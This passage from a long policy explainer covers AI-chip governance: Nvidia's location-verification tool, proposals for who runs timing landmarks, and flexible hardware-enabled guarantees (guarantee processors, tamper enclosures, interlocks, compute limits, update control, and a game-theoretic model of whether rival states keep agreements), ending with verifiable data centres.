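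Nvidia's products are better evidence. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had built location software and demonstrated it privately (*Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, carried by The Standard). The software was an optional update that used the chips' confidential-computing features, Nvidia's form of trusted execution environment. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* explains that it also timed the chips' communication with Nvidia's servers. This is close to the method Brass and Aarne described the year before.

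The resulting tool, Fleet Intelligence, also lets customers monitor their chips' performance. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use it. These companies will verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by BIS. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* reports that the tool uses communication delays and other data from the servers.

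The objection that the basic technique is "potentially infeasible" is therefore no longer convincing. Customers who install monitoring software for their own purposes have little reason to cheat, however, so the objection has more force against a system that must work when a chip's holder wants to deceive it. Fleet Intelligence also currently monitors fewer chips than Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and the announcement does not extend the requirement to distributors or to shell companies that never run a data centre.

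Nvidia made the announcement under political pressure. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had said in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Huang had resigned by mid-November 2026 but held the post again on 30 November, and then acknowledged for the first time that smugglers had taken Nvidia chips into China, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia CEO Acknowledges Chip Smuggling to China as Lawmakers Press for Probe* (2026), citing MIT Technology Review. The Senate Banking Committee called Huang to a public hearing on export controls on 3 December, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

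Some opponents object to the policy more than to the technology, warning that foreign customers may distrust chips that report their location and turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei. Brass and Aarne partly answer this concern with a check that lets owners prove roughly where their chips are without giving outsiders access to their data. They also hope that reliable checks would let the United States replace some restrictions on whole countries with narrower ones. But they discuss disabling or slowing chips that fail the check, and customers might reasonably expect a location requirement to lead to that. Foster has said he will introduce a stricter bill in 2027 to require licences for operating advanced chips.

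### Who should run the landmarks

Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen compared the available methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. In CSET's assessment, the best option is a central system that times chips' replies, with physical inspections to follow up on its leads. They consider timing more robust than other remote methods, including inspections by video, and cheaper than visiting every site as the number of chips grows. But they find "significant shortcomings" that limit its value and, they think, have had too little attention.

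They would let companies choose their own methods during a trial period, after which BIS could decide whether to require a particular one. They would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. This would make it harder to use shell companies to evade the rules, because the duty to report a missing chip would not pass to a buyer who intends to disappear.

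To avoid conflicts of interest, they recommend that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmarks. Fleet Intelligence does not meet this standard, because the chips' owners use it to verify their own equipment and its supplier also profits from selling them more chips.

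## Programmable guarantees and verifiable data centres

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would add a programmable processor that monitors what an AI chip is computing and can report on it or block it. Operating licences and location checks don't reveal what a chip is computing, because a licence depends on who has the chip and a location check depends on where it is.

The idea came from David Dalrymple of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) set out a first design. ARIA, where two of the four co-authors worked, then commissioned a three-part report, which appeared in April 2025. Petrie led the technical part and Aarne led the part on international security.

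Dalrymple originally wanted chips that would enforce agreed rules on their own, so that no authority would need to know where they were. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) explain why all four of them had concluded that early versions could not achieve this. A chip cannot detect its user's intentions, because searching a computer system for flaws involves the same computation whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. It would also be unwise to trust new physical protections without inspecting some of the devices, and inspectors need a register of who has them. The 2025 report therefore treats chips that only verify claims about their use as a major alternative to chips that enforce rules.

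### The processor, the enclosure and the interlock

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer that sits beside the AI chip or inside it. It reads data about the chip's work, checks it against a rule and signs a certificate with the result, so a company's secrets don't have to leave the device. Its design would be open source, and suspicious governments could compare it with scans of randomly chosen processors. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest making the guarantee processor powerful enough to recheck one of the 192 computing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which is about 0.5% of the chip's capacity.

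A secure enclosure surrounds both processors and the chip's memory. In one version, a conductive mesh runs through the walls, and cutting it changes its electrical resistance, which triggers a response. The device could erase its secret keys so that it can no longer sign certificates, or it could destroy the AI chip with a surge of stored charge. Petrie and Aarne think that tamper-evidence is enough for verification, but that enforcement needs an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can make it run without the rules.

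The enclosure is probably the weakest part of the proposal. IBM and Private Machines sell devices with the highest American rating for physical security, and nobody has publicly broken the current ones. But Petrie and Aarne concede that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, at an unknown cost per device. AI chips are also harder to seal than the small security processors in those products, because they give off up to 1,200 watts of heat and often need repairs. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones. One remedy is to seal spare chips inside each enclosure so that nobody has to open it when one fails.

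The interlock design makes the guarantee processor harder to bypass. An attacker might feed false readings to a device that only monitors the chip from outside its data path. With an interlock, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through a component that the guarantee processor can read or control. The designers can then treat the AI chip as a black box and do not need to trust its maker.

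Petrie and Aarne favour putting the interlock in the network interface controller, which connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Outside firms could supply a replacement controller, and the amount of traffic there is manageable. Encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take computing work equal to about 11% of the chip's capacity, compared with 0.5% for the link to the wider network. However, less of what happens inside the server is visible from the controller, so the guarantee processor would also need to read samples of the chip's memory.

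### A limit on one training run

Suppose several governments agree that nobody may train a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. The two technical designs suggest the following procedure:

1. The governments sign a firmware update containing the limit. Each guarantee processor checks the signatures against public keys it already holds, and installs the update only if enough of them are valid.
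2. The operator restarts the chips to clear their memory. Each interlock creates a new session number and sets its count to zero.
3. During training, each interlock counts its own chip's operations. When the chip sends data to another chip, the interlock attaches a log of all the chips whose work could have contributed to that data. The receiving interlock adds the new entries to its own log, and keeps the higher figure for any chip that appears in both.
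4. Before the chips combine their results, the guarantee processors add up the entries. If the total would exceed 10<sup>26</sup>, they block the operation. If training ends below the limit, they sign a certificate to that effect, which need not give the exact total.

The log's separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, chip A would add the returned 3,000 to its own 2,000 and report 5,000. The log gives the correct figure of 3,000. It would be only about 30 megabytes even with a million chips.

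A developer could still try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it into a "new" run as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would therefore require an auditor to approve large amounts of outside data, or delay its use. They calculate that with a three-month delay, a developer would need at least 30 months to reach 10<sup>27</sup> operations this way.

In a version that only verifies, the last step would not stop the developer from exceeding the limit. The developer could not get the certificate, though, and other states would have to decide how to respond. An ordinary operating licence is much cruder than either version because it lets a chip run everything or nothing. Under the programmable rule, the same chip could block one very large run while still serving customers and training small models. Officials would not have to approve each use, although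 the hardware could also support licences if governments wanted them.

The result still depends on an accurate count of each chip's operations. The interlock could take the count from the chip's counters, its instructions or its power use, all of which an attacker might try to falsify. Petrie and Aarne would prefer to log every operation and recompute a random sample, but they say this needs significant research first.

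### Prototypes, cost and timing

In August 2024, a proof of concept was in progress that used off-the-shelf parts costing less than $5,000 per unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet all the security requirements. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype could take detailed measurements of a chip's power use, but this is far short of checking a training run.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that an outside team could develop a working version for leading AI chips with $10 million to $100 million. If data centres could easily add it to existing equipment, deployment might take two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it in, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to design the new chips and for them to displace older ones at the frontier of AI development. Only the fastest retrofit could have met the goal of large-scale deployment by 2027. In April 2026, Ansari judged that hardware-enforced licences,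 a simpler form of enforcement, still had no working prototype.

### Getting rivals to trust the same device

The United States and China would each have to believe that a flexHEG contained no back door for the other. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider three ways to achieve this.

The quickest option is to review an existing design, but commercial security components are vulnerable to hostile states, as CNAS acknowledged. Chip companies also rush products to market, and their customers are poorly placed to judge the security. Aarne and Petrie would rather start from open-source projects such as OpenTitan, with more funding and outside review. Even then, reviewers might miss a deliberate weakness. Cryptographers have long suspected that the US National Security Agency planted one in Dual_EC_DRBG, a published American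 encryption standard.

Rival states could instead design the device together and require each other to justify every choice, which would make it harder to introduce a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie think this may be especially necessary for the enclosure, because engineers can often prove mathematically that software meets its specification but have no equivalent method for physical defences.

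If the states could not cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor. The device would lock unless both processors gave the same output, and one bloc's enclosure could sit inside the other's. Neither side would have to trust the other's parts, but the duplication might raise the added cost from 5% to 10%. The three approaches can be combined, for example by reviewing existing software and jointly designing a new enclosure.

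Someone could alter devices in the factory even if their design is trusted. To guard against this, Aarne and Petrie propose on-site observers, independent testing and a detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in every 1,000. If an attacker slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the examination would have a 63% chance of including at least one. For a single compromised device, the chance is 0.1%, and one may be enough to steal a powerful model. Random sampling is therefore much better at catching a secret training project, which would need many devices, than a theft. To make theft harder, they would also assign devices to customers at random, so that an attacker could not easily obtain the compromised ones.

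### Verification or enforced rules

In a verification-based agreement, states would use the hardware to prove to one another that they were following agreed norms. A state that broke the norms, or stopped providing proof, would face retaliation, probably including the others' withdrawal. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce rules that no state could rewrite alone. A state could still leave by making chips without the hardware, but the others would have time to react.

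Enforcement has a clear advantage over verification when chips disappear. A government could claim to have lost some chips and secretly use them in a hidden data centre. Verification would only show that the chips were missing, whereas chips that enforce rules themselves would keep blocking forbidden work wherever they were.

But enforcement could fail more dangerously than verification. If one state found a software flaw that freed its own chips from the rules, it could refuse to approve any change to them and leave its rivals bound. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could drop their own restrictions as soon as they detected the cheating. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect verification to be more stable in most cases. The exception would be a violation that could cause a catastrophe or win a decisive advantage within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible in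 2025.

### Who controls the updates

Whoever controls the rules could restrict much of the world's AI computing, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge a significant potential for abuse. Their main safeguard is to require unanimous consent from a small group of approvers, probably major states or blocs, so that no single government could use the rules against a rival. The drawback is that the rules can be only as strict as the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

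Each update would also expire, perhaps after three months, and the chip would lock if its owner did not install the next one. This would prevent owners from staying on older, looser rules, but it would let any single approver shut down the whole industry by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of approvers extend the existing rules. If there were only three approvers, two could still work together to pressure the third.

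A baseline ruleset would limit the harm from such a dispute. A chip with expired rules would still run certain permitted work, such as any computation on a small enough cluster or using models already approved as safe, instead of locking. Aarne and Petrie compare the ruleset to a bill of rights. They expect it to be very difficult to build into early devices, so the first chips might have expiring updates without this protection.

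Petrie and colleagues offer two broader replies to the fear of concentrated power. The first is that verification alone gives governments no new means of stopping anyone's work. The second is that governments that come to consider AI as dangerous as nuclear technology will impose some oversight anyway, and FlexHEGs could make that oversight more private and give more countries a say. This second reply depends on governments choosing the more restrained form of oversight, and Petrie and colleagues admit there is little guarantee that those who set the rules would limit their own power.

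### Would states keep to an agreement?

Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to examine whether two rival powers would keep to an agreement. Each can cooperate or secretly defect, and once one side detects a defection, both race. Cooperation is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing it or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If *C* is the chance that a race ends in catastrophe and *p* is the first defector's chance of winning if it does not, neither side gains by defecting as long as:

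*W* × (1 − *C*) × *p* < 1

In the main example, winning is worth at most 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is at least 10%. The 10% figure draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure than the survey's 5% because a race without coordination should be more dangerous. The table shows how the result changes with other values.

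| Value of winning (*W*) | Chance of catastrophe (*C*) | Agreement is stable if the defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 70% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |

Fast detection matters because it keeps the defector's chance of winning close to 50%. If the chance of catastrophe is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, defection never pays, however good the defector's chances. That threshold is 33% when winning is worth 1.5. (The appendix prints it as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its own formula.)

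Persuading the leading country to join is harder. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state with an 80% chance of winning might still join. But with the values in their main example, racing would be worth 1.08 to that state, slightly more than the agreement. It would join only if it thought the chance of catastrophe was above about 17%, or if its rival offered concessions.

The model also assumes that losing to a rival is as bad as nuclear war or human extinction. Aarne and Petrie admit that this is unrealistic and that correcting it would make defection more tempting. If losing were worth 0.2 instead of 0, the 74% limit would fall to 70%. They acknowledge that real violations come in degrees, from refusing one inspection to running a secret data centre, and need not end an agreement at once. They believe their general conclusion would survive these changes, but it is very sensitive to how much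 each government wants to win, which nobody can measure.

### Verifying a whole data centre

In a May 2025 talk, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne (2025) proposed a more gradual approach. Processors, AI chips and network chips can already attest to their identity and software, but only piecemeal. Aarne would extend attestation to the entire data centre and add physical security that outsiders could check, including tamper-evident cameras and verifiable controls on who enters.

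With a verifiable data centre, an AI company could continuously prove to a regulator that it was meeting its security requirements. It could also show another government that a model ran with particular safeguards, or that the model's reasoning was in human-readable text, without revealing the model itself. Protecting the whole building avoids having to fit a sealed, cooled box around every chip. But technicians have to enter the building for repairs, and one breach could expose many chips.

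Aarne called for research and especially for precise standards, because governments cannot require or negotiate over something they have not defined. Petrie and colleagues had expected American export controls to create some of the demand, citing the AI Diffusion Rule, which set security requirements for certain data centres abroad. Most of that rule has since been withdrawn, so the proposal now depends more on companies wanting to protect their models and reassure customers. Aarne also contributed to a 2025 University of Oxford report on verifying international AI agreements.

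### AI integrity and concentrated power

According to MATS, Aarne's recent work on AI integrity is one of several ways he hopes to counter extreme concentrations of power. Aarne and Petrie had already warned in a 2025 footnote that if a country's armed forces came to consist largely of AI systems, whoever controlled those systems would in effect control the country. Hardware guarantees might help keep such forces under democratic, civilian command, for instance by verifying who can give them orders.
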